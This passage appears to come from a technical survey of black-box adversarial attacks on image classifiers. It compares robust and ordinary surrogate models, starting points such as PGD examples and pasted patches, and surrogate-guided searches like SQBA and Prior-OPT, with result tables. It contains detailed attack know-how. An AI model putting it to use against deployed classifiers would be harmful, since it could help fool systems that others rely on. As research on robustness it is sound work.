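Suya and colleagues also attacked robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, using untargeted attacks because these models are so hard to fool. With ordinary surrogates, the PGD start barely helped. AutoZOOM's queries per success fell only from 2,632 to 2,532 on CIFAR-10 and from 50,102 to 49,776 on MNIST.

Their explanation is that ordinary and robust models rely on different features of an image. An ordinary model can use faint patterns that people don't notice, and PGD on such a model changes those patterns. A robust model has learned not to use them, so the changes don't move the image closer to the robust model's boundary.

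To test this, they replaced the three ordinary CIFAR-10 surrogates with two adversarially trained ones.

| Target | Surrogates | Direct transfers | Saving with AutoZOOM | Saving with NES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust (untargeted) | Three ordinary | 10.1% | 3.8% | 0.7% |
| Robust (untargeted) | Two robust | 40.7% | 20.5% | 32.1% |
| Ordinary (targeted) | Three ordinary | 63.6% | 77.1% | 68.9% |
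| Ordinary (targeted) | Two robust | 18.4% | 35.7% | 31.2% |

For both ordinary and robust targets, the best surrogates were those trained the same way. The surrogates also differed in design. The ordinary ones were small, simple networks, and the robust ones were a DenseNet and a ResNet. But design can't explain the bottom row, because the ordinary target was itself a DenseNet, and switching to the robust surrogates made transfer much worse even though they included a DenseNet.

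The query savings on the robust model look small partly because of how they are measured. AutoZOOM failed on 36% of the images from the original start, and each failure used all 4,000 queries. These failures account for about 84% of all queries used, and a better start saves queries on them only if it turns them into successes. With ordinary surrogates, the attack succeeded on ten more images out of 1,000, which is enough to explain the whole 3.8% saving. With robust surrogates, it succeeded on 44 more, which accounts for about 70% of the saving.

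The candidate's worst result in the paper came with ordinary surrogates and AutoZOOM, where the original image was the better start for 269 of the 1,000 images. With robust surrogates, that number fell to about 45. These counts probably make the candidates look better than they were. With NES and ordinary surrogates, the candidate was reportedly the better start for 85% of the images, but neither start led to success on more than about 38%. The count must therefore treat ties as wins for the candidate or leave out the images that neither search solved.

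An attacker often doesn't know whether the target is robust, so Suya and colleagues looked for a group of surrogates that would work on both ordinary and robust targets. They tried all 31 combinations of the five CIFAR-10 surrogates and found none that did. Using all five gave a transfer rate of 63.5% to the ordinary model but only 9.5% to the robust one, almost the same as using the three ordinary surrogates alone. They suspected that PGD raises the summed loss mainly by fooling the ordinary surrogates, which are easier to attack than the robust ones. The winners of the 2018 contest avoided this problem by attacking each surrogate separately.

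### How robust should a surrogate be?

Later work has tested surrogates on many more models, mostly with transfer attacks alone. These studies don't measure how many queries a search needs when it starts from a failed candidate. But in the CIFAR-10 results above, higher transfer rates came with larger query savings, so a surrogate that transfers well is likely to provide good starting points too.

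A slightly robust source model can help an attack even against ordinary models. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon made targeted examples on ResNet-50 models trained with perturbations of different sizes. The attack ran for 300 steps with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The table gives the share of examples that three ordinary models assigned to the chosen class. CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions.

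| ℓ2 size used to train the source | VGG-16 | Vision transformer | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 40.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

A perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 0.1 typically changes each pixel value in an ImageNet picture by less than a tenth of one level out of 255. Training against perturbations this small nearly doubled transfer to VGG-16 and raised transfer to the vision transformer more than eightfold. For convolutional targets, transfer peaked at a training perturbation size of about 0.1 and then declined.

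Springer and colleagues suggest that a slightly robust model relies on features that overlap with those of every ordinary model they tested, while a highly robust model ignores many of the features ordinary models use. Against robust targets, transfer showed no such peak and kept improving as the source became more robust. Both findings fit the CIFAR-10 results of Suya and colleagues, in which the robust surrogates had the same kind of strong adversarial training as the robust target.

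Two large studies support matching the surrogate to the target. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) ran untargeted attacks on ImageNet models with a budget of 4/255. Most of the attacks used the same network design for ordinary and robust surrogates, to isolate the effect of training. Ordinary surrogates did better by 35 percentage points on average against an ordinary ResNet-50, while robust surrogates did better by about 6 points against robust models.

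Six points is a large relative gain, because these attacks otherwise hardly ever succeed on strong defences. One of them, BASES, is a hybrid that uses the target's outputs to adjust the weight of each surrogate. Its success rate against Swin-L, a highly robust transformer, rose from 1.3% with ordinary surrogates to 12.6% after the researchers added robust ones. Djilani and colleagues also measured gradient alignment, the cosine term in Demontis and colleagues' formula, on 1,000 images. They found that the gradients of robust targets were better aligned with those of robust surrogates, even when the models differed in design and size.

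In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) reached a similar conclusion with nine attacks and 181 models. They also tested whether more robust surrogates work better against defended CIFAR-10 models. Across ten surrogates, the correlation between robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. They concluded that the degree of robustness matters little, but ten surrogates are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

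*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, December 2025) found instead that robust surrogates work better against both kinds of target. It trained 36 network designs adversarially and tested a selection of them against ordinary versions of the same designs. The table compares its results with those of the other two studies. Each figure is the share of images the target misclassified after an untargeted attack.

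| Study | ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary target, ordinary surrogate | Ordinary target, robust surrogate | Robust target, ordinary surrogate | Robust target, robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Djilani and colleagues, one attack (GHOST) | 4/255 | 49.4% | 18.0% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet | 4/255 | 57.4% | 32.4% | 30.0% | 32.6% |
| Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 77.4% | 26.8% | 14.8% | 21.3% |
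| Awad and colleagues, ImageNet | 16/255 | 67.1% | 73.4% | 51.9% | 86.8% |

The figures from Fenaux and from Awad include images that the target misclassifies without any attack. In the ImageNet tests by Fenaux and colleagues, these made up 24% of the images for ordinary models and 28% for defended ones, so most of the 30.0% in the second row isn't due to the attack.

The studies agree that a robust surrogate works better against a robust target, but they disagree about ordinary targets. Two differences in the December 2025 study could explain the disagreement. Its surrogates were only mildly robust, having been trained with perturbations of 2/255, and Springer and colleagues had found that mild robustness helps. Its attack budget was also two to four times as large as in the other studies.

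The budget seems to matter a great deal. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made PGD examples on a robust Swin-B transformer with a budget of 16/255, and these fooled four ordinary models 78.5% of the time on average. Examples from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the other ordinary models only 6.2% of the time. The two source models differ in design as well as training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of robust training, but it shows that examples from a robust model can transfer very well to ordinary models when the budget is large.

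With a budget of 4/255, the advantage disappeared. Examples made on a robust ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 only 5.6% of the time, and examples made on the ordinary model fooled the robust one 0.4% of the time. PGD fooled the robust ResNet-50 itself on only 32.2% of images, so most of the examples made on it never crossed its own decision boundary and had little chance of crossing another model's.

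Wang, Zheng and colleagues interpret the results at 16/255 differently. They argue that a perturbation of that size can damage an image's content enough to confuse almost any model, so a high success rate need not mean that the models share a weakness. The cause of the error matters less for a transferred start, because the attacker needs only a wrong label and can shrink the perturbation afterwards. A robust surrogate with a large initial budget might therefore suit an attacker who knows nothing about the target's training and plans to run a boundary search. None of these studies tried that combination, and the starting image could need more shrinking than one from a well-matched surrogate with a smaller budget.

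Suya and colleagues also suggest that an attacker with several images try different groups of surrogates on the first few and keep the group that transfers best. Each trial uses one query and needs only the label the target returns. At the CIFAR-10 transfer rates above, 20 trials per group against the robust model would produce about two successes with the ordinary surrogates and eight with the robust ones. That difference would usually be enough to choose the better group.

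## Starting points made without gradients

Suya and colleagues found that score-based searches usually did better starting from a failed PGD example than from the original image, but they tested no other starting points. A label-only search can start from any image that the target misclassifies, so it doesn't need a gradient attack to find one. Several groups have made starting points from ordinary photographs, or from the original image alone, that work far better than noise.

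### What makes a start good

The usual starts, which *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also uses, are random noise for an untargeted attack and an image of the chosen class for a targeted one. Both are a long way from the original. Liu and colleagues compared several untargeted starts on an ImageNet ResNet-50:

| Start | Mean ℓ2 size | Mean ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 49.4 | 0.363 |
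| Uniform noise | 49.7 | 0.315 |
| Random image of another class | 55.2 | 0.362 |
| Noise matched to the image's frequencies | 28.9 | 0.078 |

The last row shows their own method, which needs neither queries nor a surrogate. It cuts the original image into small blocks and splits each block into frequencies, from broad shading to fine detail. It adds more noise to the frequencies that vary a lot from block to block, because models tend to be more sensitive to them. The attack then turns the noise back into pixels and keeps only the sign of each change.

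This start was closer to the original image than the others and also better aligned with the signs of the target's gradient. A transferred PGD example with a budget of 8/255 would still be less than half as far from the original, at 12.2 or less, but it can be used only on images where the attack transfers.

Targeted attacks are harder to start because most directions never reach the chosen class. Yuan and colleagues took the difference between an original image and a reference photograph, kept only the sign of each value, and moved the original in that direction. On ImageNet, 10.1% of these directions reached the chosen class when the photograph came from that class, and 0.5% did when it didn't. At the 10.1% rate, 22 independent directions would have about a 90% chance of including a successful one. But nearly identical directions tend to succeed or fail together, so their attack varies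 the photographs and tests each direction with a single query.

Distance can help choose among several starting points that work. *CGBA* (2023) searches towards a few photographs of the chosen class and keeps the nearest boundary point, and reports that this can improve an attack significantly. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) instead uses an edge-guided search to bring one such photograph closer to the original, then starts a boundary attack from the result. It argues that studying the boundary's local shape wastes queries while the image is still far from the original.

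### Copy and Paste

*Copy and Paste* (Brunner, Diehl and Knoll, 2019) added the criterion that a good starting point, besides being close to the original image, should differ from it in only a small region, so that the search has fewer colour values to adjust. An ImageNet picture at the paper's resolution of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 colour values.

Their method pastes pieces of the chosen class into the original image:

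1. Use a surrogate to find the parts of several photographs that matter most for the chosen label, such as an animal's eyes and nose.
2. Smooth and enlarge these areas into solid patches.
3. Blend patches into the original at random sizes and positions, making 50 candidates.
4. Send the candidates to the target, nearest to the original first, and stop at the first one that gets the chosen label.

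The method usually succeeded within ten candidates. It still uses a surrogate, and Brunner and colleagues concede that one could interpret it as a transfer attack. But the surrogate only helps cut out the patches, and another way of segmenting the photographs could replace it.

They tested the starts on 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a random target class, against an Inception-v3 classifier. They ran the search with the Biased Boundary Attack, without its surrogate gradients. An attack counted as successful once the ℓ2 distance from the original image fell below 25.89, which is a typical change of about 13 levels out of 255 in each color value.

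| Search and start | Success within 500 queries | Within 5,000 | Within 15,000 | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, nearest photograph of the class | 4% | 46% | 80% | 5,485 |
| Standard settings, patches | 29% | 75% | 90% | 1,541 |
| Retuned settings, patches | 32% | 86% | 96% | 1,028 |

The paper's headline figure, an 81% cut in queries, compares the top and bottom rows. The new start alone cut queries by 72%. The rest came from retuning the search to suit the patches, but the retuned search was not also run from the nearest photograph, so the effect of tuning alone is unknown. However, the baseline was already a better start than the usual random photograph of the class.

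One example shows that a search's progress depends on more than its starting distance. With "lion" as the chosen class, the search from a full photograph started at a distance of 152.7, reached 29.3 after 5,000 queries, and got only to 22.4 after another 5,000. The search from the patches started at 29.5 and reached 14.8 within 500 queries. The photograph had left differences all over the image, while the patches had confined them to a small area.

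Part of the saving in queries comes from how the test defines success. One start, a wombat with a piece of a garter snake pasted in, was already within the limit at 17.0, so it counted as a success after a single query. If the patch covered 1% of the picture, its colour values would differ plainly from the original, by about 84 levels. Brunner and colleagues argue that an image that visibly contains both a car and a dog should not count as adversarial. But the search later reduced the perturbation to 1.47, so the start was useful as well as technically successful.

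They did not test a PGD-made start. For targeted attacks, the patches' main advantage may be reliability. The patches produced a working start for all 1,000 images, whereas only 3.4% of Suya and colleagues' PGD candidates transferred directly on ImageNet. That comparison favors the patches because, unlike the PGD candidates, they had no size limit and did not have to reach the least likely class.

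### Searches that get stuck

The ten Boundary Attack runs by Brendel and colleagues ended at similar distances, but a larger test showed more variation. In *BOSH*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2019) tried about 400 random starts on one MNIST image. They used Sign-OPT, a ray search that checks only whether a small change of direction brings the boundary closer. The final perturbations had ℓ2 sizes from 1.36 to 1.55, while those from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which has full access to the model, mostly fell between 1.41 and 1.47. Against a model made of decision trees, whose boundary has many more dents, the label-only Sign-OPT results ranged from 0.5 to 1.5.

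Xiao and colleagues say the spread is wider because a label-only search can move only along the boundary, whereas a gradient attack can also move on either side of it. A search on the boundary stops at a local minimum, a point closer to the original than the boundary points around it but not the closest overall.

Their remedy starts with a pool of 30 random directions. It runs Sign-OPT from each for a while, drops the half with the largest perturbations, and adds new directions modelled on the best ones so far. It then repeats the process with longer runs. The table shows the results on 100 MNIST digits.

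| Strategy | Initial directions | Mean ℓ2 size | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 1 | 1.07 | 25,456 |
| Full run from every start, keep the best | 30 | 0.98 | 771,283 |
| Drop weak starts early | 30 | 0.99 | 161,183 |
| Drop weak starts and add new ones | 30 | 0.91 | 252,014 |
| Full run from every start, keep the best | 100 | 0.91 | 2,567,382 |

Dropping weak starts early kept nearly all the benefit of 30 full runs with about a fifth of the queries. Adding new directions helped further, and the final best direction was usually one of these. On ImageNet, the full method reduced the mean from 1.43 to 1.18.

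The paper's claimed tenfold saving is relative to 100 full runs, and the pool still uses ten times as many queries as a single run. The first cut came after 3,500 queries per start on MNIST and 6,000 on ImageNet, so the method suits a researcher measuring a model's robustness much better than an attacker with 1,000 queries.

Targeted attacks depend more on the starting image. In *RamBoAttack*, Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2021) attacked every CIFAR-10 test image towards each of the nine other classes, using 90,000 pairs of an original and a starting image. They called a pair hard if the perturbation was still above a set size, such as 0.9, after 50,000 queries. In one hard case, the attack was trying to get a car classified as a dog, and even 100,000 queries did not reduce the perturbation further.

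Vo and colleagues tested whether hard pairs simply involve images that are difficult to attack from any starting point. They took 100 hard pairs for each group of attacks and tried ten different starting images for each original. The final perturbation sizes varied widely with the starting image. On easier pairs the attacks reached similar results, so the risk seems concentrated in a minority of cases.

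They also built a two-dimensional boundary with a local minimum and ran each attack 100,000 times from the same starting point. The Boundary Attack and Sign-OPT never found the closest point, and HopSkipJump found it in 2.5% of runs. From other starting points, all three could find it.

RamBoAttack is designed to escape from a bad region rather than choose a better starting point. It runs HopSkipJump or Sign-OPT until progress stalls, then picks small square blocks of the image at random and moves their colour values towards those of the original image. It keeps each change that preserves the chosen label. When this stalls too, Sign-OPT refines the result. Because the block changes don't follow an estimated gradient, they can escape a local minimum that traps the other searches.

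The next table gives ℓ2 perturbation sizes after 50,000 queries, for 900 targeted pairs on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet that Vo and colleagues balanced across classes. The RamBoAttack row is for the version that starts with HopSkipJump.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 mean | CIFAR-10 median | ImageNet mean | ImageNet median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 0.399 | 0.319 | 23.73 | 20.71 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.460 | 0.273 | 7.09 | 4.87 |
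| Sign-OPT | 0.420 | 0.267 | 7.79 | 5.87 |
| RamBoAttack | 0.300 | 0.260 | 4.80 | 3.92 |

On CIFAR-10, RamBoAttack's median perturbation is 5% smaller than HopSkipJump's, and its mean is 35% smaller. Most searches were already doing well, and the gain came from improving the few that had got stuck. Bad starts appear to matter much less in untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, where RamBoAttack did about as well as HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT.

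### Why one transferred example is a gamble

If the distance to the boundary has several local minima, a search that starts closer to the original input can still get stuck in a worse one and end with a larger perturbation. An attacker who starts from a single transferred example relies on it being in a region that leads to a good minimum, and the size of its perturbation is only weak evidence of that.

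Trying several starts would reduce the risk of ending in a bad region. If one start in five led to a bad region, three independent starts would all fail less than 1% of the time. But repeated PGD runs on one surrogate may be far from independent. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) ran two-step PGD 100 times on one image, using a robust CIFAR-10 model, and found that the results were not diverse. Starts from different surrogates, or a mixture of PGD examples and pasted patches, would probably be less likely to all fail together.

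The winners of the 2018 contest measured 22 directions but started their walk only from the one with the nearest boundary. A more cautious version would walk briefly from the best three or four, then drop the weaker ones, as the pool method does. Nobody seems to have tried this with transferred starts. It would use extra queries, and Vo and colleagues warn that testing extra starts makes an attack easier to detect.

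### PGD starts at equal query cost

None of the three papers from 2019 to 2021 compares its starts with PGD starts, and the 2026 comparison by Liu and colleagues doesn't include PGD starts either. Ma and colleagues did make that comparison, for untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. The PGD start led early and then fell behind on only one of their five target models, Inception-v4. The table shows mean ℓ2 perturbation sizes from both kinds of start, at equal numbers of queries, for the Biased Boundary Attack and for Prior-OPT, Ma and colleagues' ray search, which usually starts from a random direction.

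| Target | Biased Boundary, 10,000 queries: usual / PGD start | Prior-OPT, 2,000 queries: usual / PGD start | Prior-OPT, 10,000 queries: usual / PGD start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 14.19 / 11.30 | 18.14 / 12.19 | 4.03 / 4.55 |
| ResNet-101 | 7.30 / 4.03 | 7.10 / 3.81 | 2.16 / 2.11 |
| SENet-154 | 8.98 / 6.11 | 14.23 / 8.43 | 3.39 / 3.22 |
| ViT (transformer) | 8.60 / 6.48 | 11.71 / 6.65 | 3.75 / 3.51 |
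| GC ViT (transformer) | 9.19 / 7.13 | 18.96 / 10.71 | 4.45 / 3.96 |

The PGD start helps for longer when the search is slower. With the slower Biased Boundary Attack, it reduced the perturbation by 20% to 45% after 10,000 queries. With Prior-OPT, the reduction was 33% to 46% after 2,000 queries but at most 11% after 10,000. On Inception-v4, the PGD start fell behind between 3,000 and 4,000 queries.

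The success rates on Inception-v4 suggest that this may be because a PGD start helps most images but traps a few in bad regions. After 1,000 queries, Prior-OPT had brought 64.7% of images below a perturbation size of 16.4 from the PGD start, compared with 17.8% from random directions. After 5,000 queries, 75 of the 1,000 images were still above that size with the PGD start, compared with only 36 with the random start. This evidence is only suggestive, because Prior-Sign-OPT, a closely related search, did better from the PGD start on all five targets.

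The surrogate gradients that guide all these searches could also make up for a poor start. Random directions are also a weaker baseline than noise matched to the image's frequencies. In the targeted tests, where a bad start does the most harm, Ma and colleagues started every method from the same photograph of the target class, so a PGD start has not yet been compared with pasted patches at an equal number of queries.

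## Using surrogate gradients during the search instead of only at the start

A transferred start uses the surrogate only once. But the attacker owns the surrogate and can compute its gradient at every image the search visits without querying the target. Four attacks published between 2018 and 2025 use these gradients to choose the search's steps. They differ mainly in how they weight the surrogate's gradient.

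Surrogate gradients can help during the search even when they have only a small cosine with the target's gradient, because images have so many dimensions. Suya and colleagues had set this idea aside because the surrogate gradients were nearly at right angles to the target's. On an ImageNet picture with 150,528 colour values, a random direction has an average absolute cosine of about 0.002 with the target's gradient. A surrogate gradient 84 degrees from the target's has a cosine of 0.1, nearly 50 times as large.

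### Biased random steps

The Biased Boundary Attack, from *Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018), keeps the Boundary Attack's procedure and changes how it draws the noise. It uses three biases:

- **Image frequency.** Perlin noise, a smooth pattern from computer graphics, replaces noise that is independent at each pixel.
- **Regional mask.** The noise is stronger where the current image already differs from the original. CAB later used nearly the same idea.
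- **Surrogate gradient.** Each sideways step leans towards the surrogate's gradient.

The Boundary Attack's sideways steps lie in the plane perpendicular to the line between the current image and the original. A surrogate gradient usually points partly along that line, so the attack first projects it onto the plane. It then scales the noise and the projected gradient to the same length and mixes them:

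step = (1 − w) · noise + w · projected gradient

The steps are random when w = 0, and when w = 1 each step follows only the surrogate's gradient, like one iteration of PGD. Ma and colleagues recommend w = 0.3.

At w = 0.3, the mixed step has a cosine of about 0.39 with the surrogate's gradient. If that gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with the target's, it contributes about 0.039 to the step's cosine with the target's gradient, over 15 times what independent noise typically contributes. Almost every candidate then moves deeper into the wrong region. If the surrogate's cosine is −0.1 instead, almost every candidate moves back towards the correct label because the noise is too small to offset the surrogate's contribution. Ma and colleagues' main objection to a fixed w is that its performance therefore depends on the surrogate.

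On the targeted task of the 2018 contest, where this attack came second, the median distance was 20.2 with the plain search, 15.1 with smooth noise added, and 9.5 with surrogate gradients added as well. These distances correspond to typical changes of about 46, 35 and 22 levels out of 255 per colour value. Adding surrogate gradients therefore reduced the perturbation by a larger proportion than adding smooth noise did.

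*Guessing Smart* provides untargeted evidence only for smooth noise. Random guessing, without a walk along the boundary, found adversarial images at a median distance of 11.15 with ordinary noise and 4.28 with Perlin noise, which is smooth. Smooth noise would therefore also make a better starting point than ordinary noise.

### Surrogate first, random probes later

Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024), in *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, avoid choosing a weight by using only one source of gradients at a time. Their Small-Query Black-box Attack (SQBA) works as follows:

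1. Perturb the original image along the signs of the surrogate's gradient, then use a binary search on the target to move back to the boundary.
2. Compute several surrogate gradients, at different points on the line between the original image and an adversarial example made on the surrogate.
3. Try a small step along each gradient and keep the one whose result still fools the target at the shortest distance from the original.
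4. Move in that direction, then run another binary search back towards the original.
5. Repeat until only very short moves keep the target fooled, then switch to HopSkipJump's method, which estimates a direction from random probes.

The second step uses several points because the surrogate's gradient at the original image points almost straight along the line to the adversarial example. A boundary search already has that direction and needs a sideways one. In a test on 500 images from each of two datasets, Park and colleagues found that the gradient turned quickly along the line and was nearly at right angles to it about a fifth of the way to the adversarial example.

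After the switch, SQBA uses 10√(t + 1) random probes at iteration t. It uses 14 at the first iteration and reaches 100, the number HopSkipJump normally starts with, only at the 99th.

Park and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on 1,000 images per dataset. An attack succeeded if the length of the perturbation was at most a tenth of the length of the image, with both treated as vectors. For an image of medium brightness, that allows a typical pixel change of about 13 levels. The table gives success rates. Within each row, the two surrogate-based attacks use the same surrogate.

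| Target | Queries | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump | Biased Boundary Attack | SQBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 2.9% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 28.1% |
| | 1,000 | 4.5% | 60.5% | 30.3% | 79.2% |
| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 9.3% | 3.9% | 11.9% | 71.9% |
| | 1,000 | 16.1% | 85.6% | 73.8% | 95.6% |
| EfficientNet-b3, ImageNet | 100 | 2.7% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 30.4% |
| | 1,000 | 3.4% | 24.6% | 21.6% | 53.2% |
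| VGG-16, ImageNet | 100 | 5.0% | 2.2% | 6.3% | 65.5% |
| | 1,000 | 9.0% | 40.8% | 40.6% | 80.9% |

The biases also helped the Boundary Attack in the untargeted case. On every target, its success rate after 1,000 queries was at least four times as high with the biases as without them.

SQBA's large lead is harder to interpret because SQBA started from a surrogate gradient, while Park and colleagues started the Biased Boundary Attack from random noise. SQBA had most of its lead after 100 queries, when the searches had made little progress. Between 100 and 1,000 queries on VGG-16, SQBA's success rate rose by 15 percentage points and HopSkipJump's by 39. The starting point therefore probably mattered more than the later guidance, though running HopSkipJump from SQBA's starting point would have been a better test.

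The advantage nearly vanished against adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. On a robust ResNet-18, SQBA succeeded on 22.5% of images after 1,000 queries, compared with 22.1% for HopSkipJump and 5.9% for the Biased Boundary Attack. The surrogates had ordinary training, so this fits the results of Suya and colleagues on robust targets. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their attack gets worse when the surrogate's gradients differ from the target's.

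### Searching over rays

Prior-Sign-OPT and Prior-OPT, the two attacks by Ma and colleagues, use the target's answers to correct the surrogate's gradient. Both are ray searches. If x is the original image and θ a direction, the quantity to minimise is

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which the target misclassifies x + λ · θ/‖θ‖

The distance to the boundary along θ is g(θ), which is infinite if the ray never reaches a wrong label. Each measurement of g takes a binary search with many queries, so estimating its gradient by measuring g in hundreds of nearby directions would take far too many queries.

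Sign-OPT, the ray search that Xiao and colleagues used in their tests of random starts, needs one query per nearby direction. It turns θ slightly towards a random direction u, keeps the distance at g(θ), and sends the resulting image to the target. A wrong label means that the boundary is closer in the turned direction, and a correct one means that it is farther away. The estimate of the gradient is

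v = Σ sign( g(θ + σuᵢ) − g(θ) ) · uᵢ

where σ is a small number and the directions u₁ to u_q are random and perpendicular to one another. The search takes a step along −v and measures the new distance. Each query supplies only a plus or a minus, so the estimate ignores how much each direction matters.

The surrogate has a boundary distance of its own, and finding it costs no queries to the target. But a binary search has no gradient to compute, so Ma and colleagues use a loss that does have one. For an untargeted attack, it is

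h(θ, λ) = (surrogate's score for the correct class) − (its highest score for any other class)

at the image x + λ · θ/‖θ‖. This loss is positive while the surrogate is right and zero on its boundary. Writing ĝ for the surrogate's boundary distance, h(θ, ĝ(θ)) = 0 for every nearby θ. Differentiating both sides gives

∇ĝ(θ) = −∇_θ h / (∂h/∂λ)

with both derivatives taken at the boundary. The denominator is a single number, so the gradient of the loss points along the same line as the gradient of the distance. It is normally negative, because h falls as the image crosses the boundary, so the two gradients also point the same way. The attacker therefore finds the surrogate's boundary along θ by binary search, computes an ordinary gradient there and uses it as an extra direction, called a prior.

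The two-dimensional example from earlier shows why the search must keep checking this direction against the target. The source's boundary is nearest at 0 degrees and the target's at 30 degrees. Suppose a search starts at 80 degrees, where the target's boundary is 1.87 away. The source's gradient points towards smaller angles, and following it to 30 degrees shortens the distance to 1.20. Continuing to 0 degrees would lengthen it again, to 1.39.

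Ma and colleagues found a similar stall when they removed the random directions and used only surrogate gradients. In targeted attacks on GC ViT, a transformer, the mean perturbation with one surrogate was 51.3 after 2,000 queries and still 51.0 after 20,000. Sign-OPT, which uses random directions and no surrogate, reduced it to 13.2.

### Two ways to weight the prior

Prior-Sign-OPT replaces one of the q random directions with the surrogate's gradient and uses one query to find that direction's sign. It can therefore reverse a gradient that points the wrong way, which the Biased Boundary Attack can't do, but it gives a very good gradient no more weight than a random direction.

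Prior-OPT measures how good the prior is. It first combines the random directions into one, r, using their signs as before. It then measures how quickly the target's boundary distance changes along the prior p and along r:

v = [ (g(θ + σp) − g(θ)) / σ ] · p + [ (g(θ + σr) − g(θ)) / σ ] · r

Both p and r have length 1. The slopes in brackets are the weights, so a useless prior gets a weight near zero and a misleading one gets a negative weight. With several surrogates, each has its own term. Both methods first make all the directions perpendicular to one another, so that a direction shared by similar surrogates isn't counted twice.

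Ma and colleagues derived the expected cosine between each estimate and the true gradient of g. Let d be the number of colour values, q the number of directions and α the cosine between the prior and the true gradient, ignoring its sign. A random direction has an average cosine, again ignoring the sign, of

c = Γ(d/2) / ( Γ((d + 1)/2) · √π ) ≈ √(2/(πd))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large d and a single surrogate, the expected cosines are approximately:

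- Sign-OPT: √q · c
- Prior-Sign-OPT: [ α + (q − 1) · √(1 − α²) · c ] / √q
- Prior-OPT: √( α² + (q − 1) · (1 − α²) · c² )

The last expression is a lower bound, but the upper bound is almost the same in the cases below.

For an ImageNet image, d = 150,528 and c is about 0.00206. With q = 200, Sign-OPT's expected cosine is 14.14 × 0.00206 = 0.029. If one of the directions is a prior with a cosine of 0.1, Prior-Sign-OPT gets (0.1 + 0.407)/14.14 = 0.036 and Prior-OPT gets √(0.01 + 0.00083) = 0.104.

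Prior-Sign-OPT gains so little because it gives all 200 directions the same weight. Each makes up 1/√200, or 0.071, of the unit-length estimate, so a surrogate gradient whose cosine with the true gradient is 0.1 adds only 0.1 × 0.071 = 0.007 to the estimate's cosine with the true gradient. Even a perfect surrogate gradient would raise that cosine only to 0.071, because the other 199 directions would then add only noise.

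Prior-OPT weights the combined random directions and the prior by the slope along each. The combined random directions have a cosine of about 0.029 with the true gradient and the prior has a cosine of 0.1, so the prior gets about 3.5 times the weight. With weights proportional to the cosines, the squared cosine of the result is the sum of the two squared cosines, so the result is at least as good as the better of the two parts. Sign-OPT would need about 2,400 random directions per step to match this one prior.

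These formulas explain why nearly perpendicular gradients can help so much. A gradient with a cosine of 0.1 is a weak guide by itself, but 200 queries in random directions provide less than a third as much guidance. The formulas assume tiny changes of direction and exact measurements, so they describe a single step better than a whole search.

The surrogate matters less on small images. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 colour values, so random directions are much better aligned with the gradient than on larger images. The table shows the expected cosines for both image sizes with q = 200 and α = 0.1.

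| Estimate | ImageNet, 150,528 values | CIFAR-10, 3,072 values |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 0.029 | 0.204 |
| Prior-Sign-OPT | 0.036 | 0.209 |
| Prior-OPT | 0.104 | 0.225 |

On CIFAR-10, Prior-Sign-OPT can perform worse with a very good surrogate than with none. Ma and colleagues calculate that this happens once the cosine similarity between the prior and the true gradient reaches 0.612.

With one surrogate, Prior-OPT also needs two extra binary searches per step for its measurements. If each search takes 20 queries, each step's estimate takes 239 queries instead of 200. If Prior-Sign-OPT used the extra 39 queries for random directions, its expected cosine would rise to 0.227 on CIFAR-10, slightly above Prior-OPT's, but only to 0.038 on ImageNet.

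### Results against eleven other attacks

Ma and colleagues compared their methods with eleven label-only attacks, including HopSkipJump, Sign-OPT, the evolutionary search, the Biased Boundary Attack and SQBA. They used 1,000 images per dataset and eight ImageNet target models. After 10,000 queries in untargeted attacks, SQBA with the better of its surrogates had the smallest mean perturbation of the eleven on all eight targets. The table gives these mean ℓ2 sizes. ConViT is a transformer with some features of a convolutional network.

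| Target | Surrogate | Sign-OPT (no surrogate) | Biased Boundary Attack | SQBA | Prior-Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | 4.75 | 7.30 | 3.56 | 3.02 | 2.16 |
| SENet-154 | ResNet-50 | 5.11 | 8.98 | 4.33 | 4.22 | 3.39 |
| Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | 8.79 | 14.19 | 7.42 | 5.84 | 4.03 |
| ViT | ResNet-50 | 4.57 | 9.57 | 5.20 | 4.85 | 5.20 |
| ViT | ConViT | 4.57 | 8.60 | 4.45 | 4.31 | 3.75 |
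| Swin Transformer | ResNet-50 | 9.90 | 14.08 | 7.56 | 9.25 | 9.63 |
| Swin Transformer | ConViT | 9.90 | 12.38 | 5.88 | 7.62 | 5.56 |

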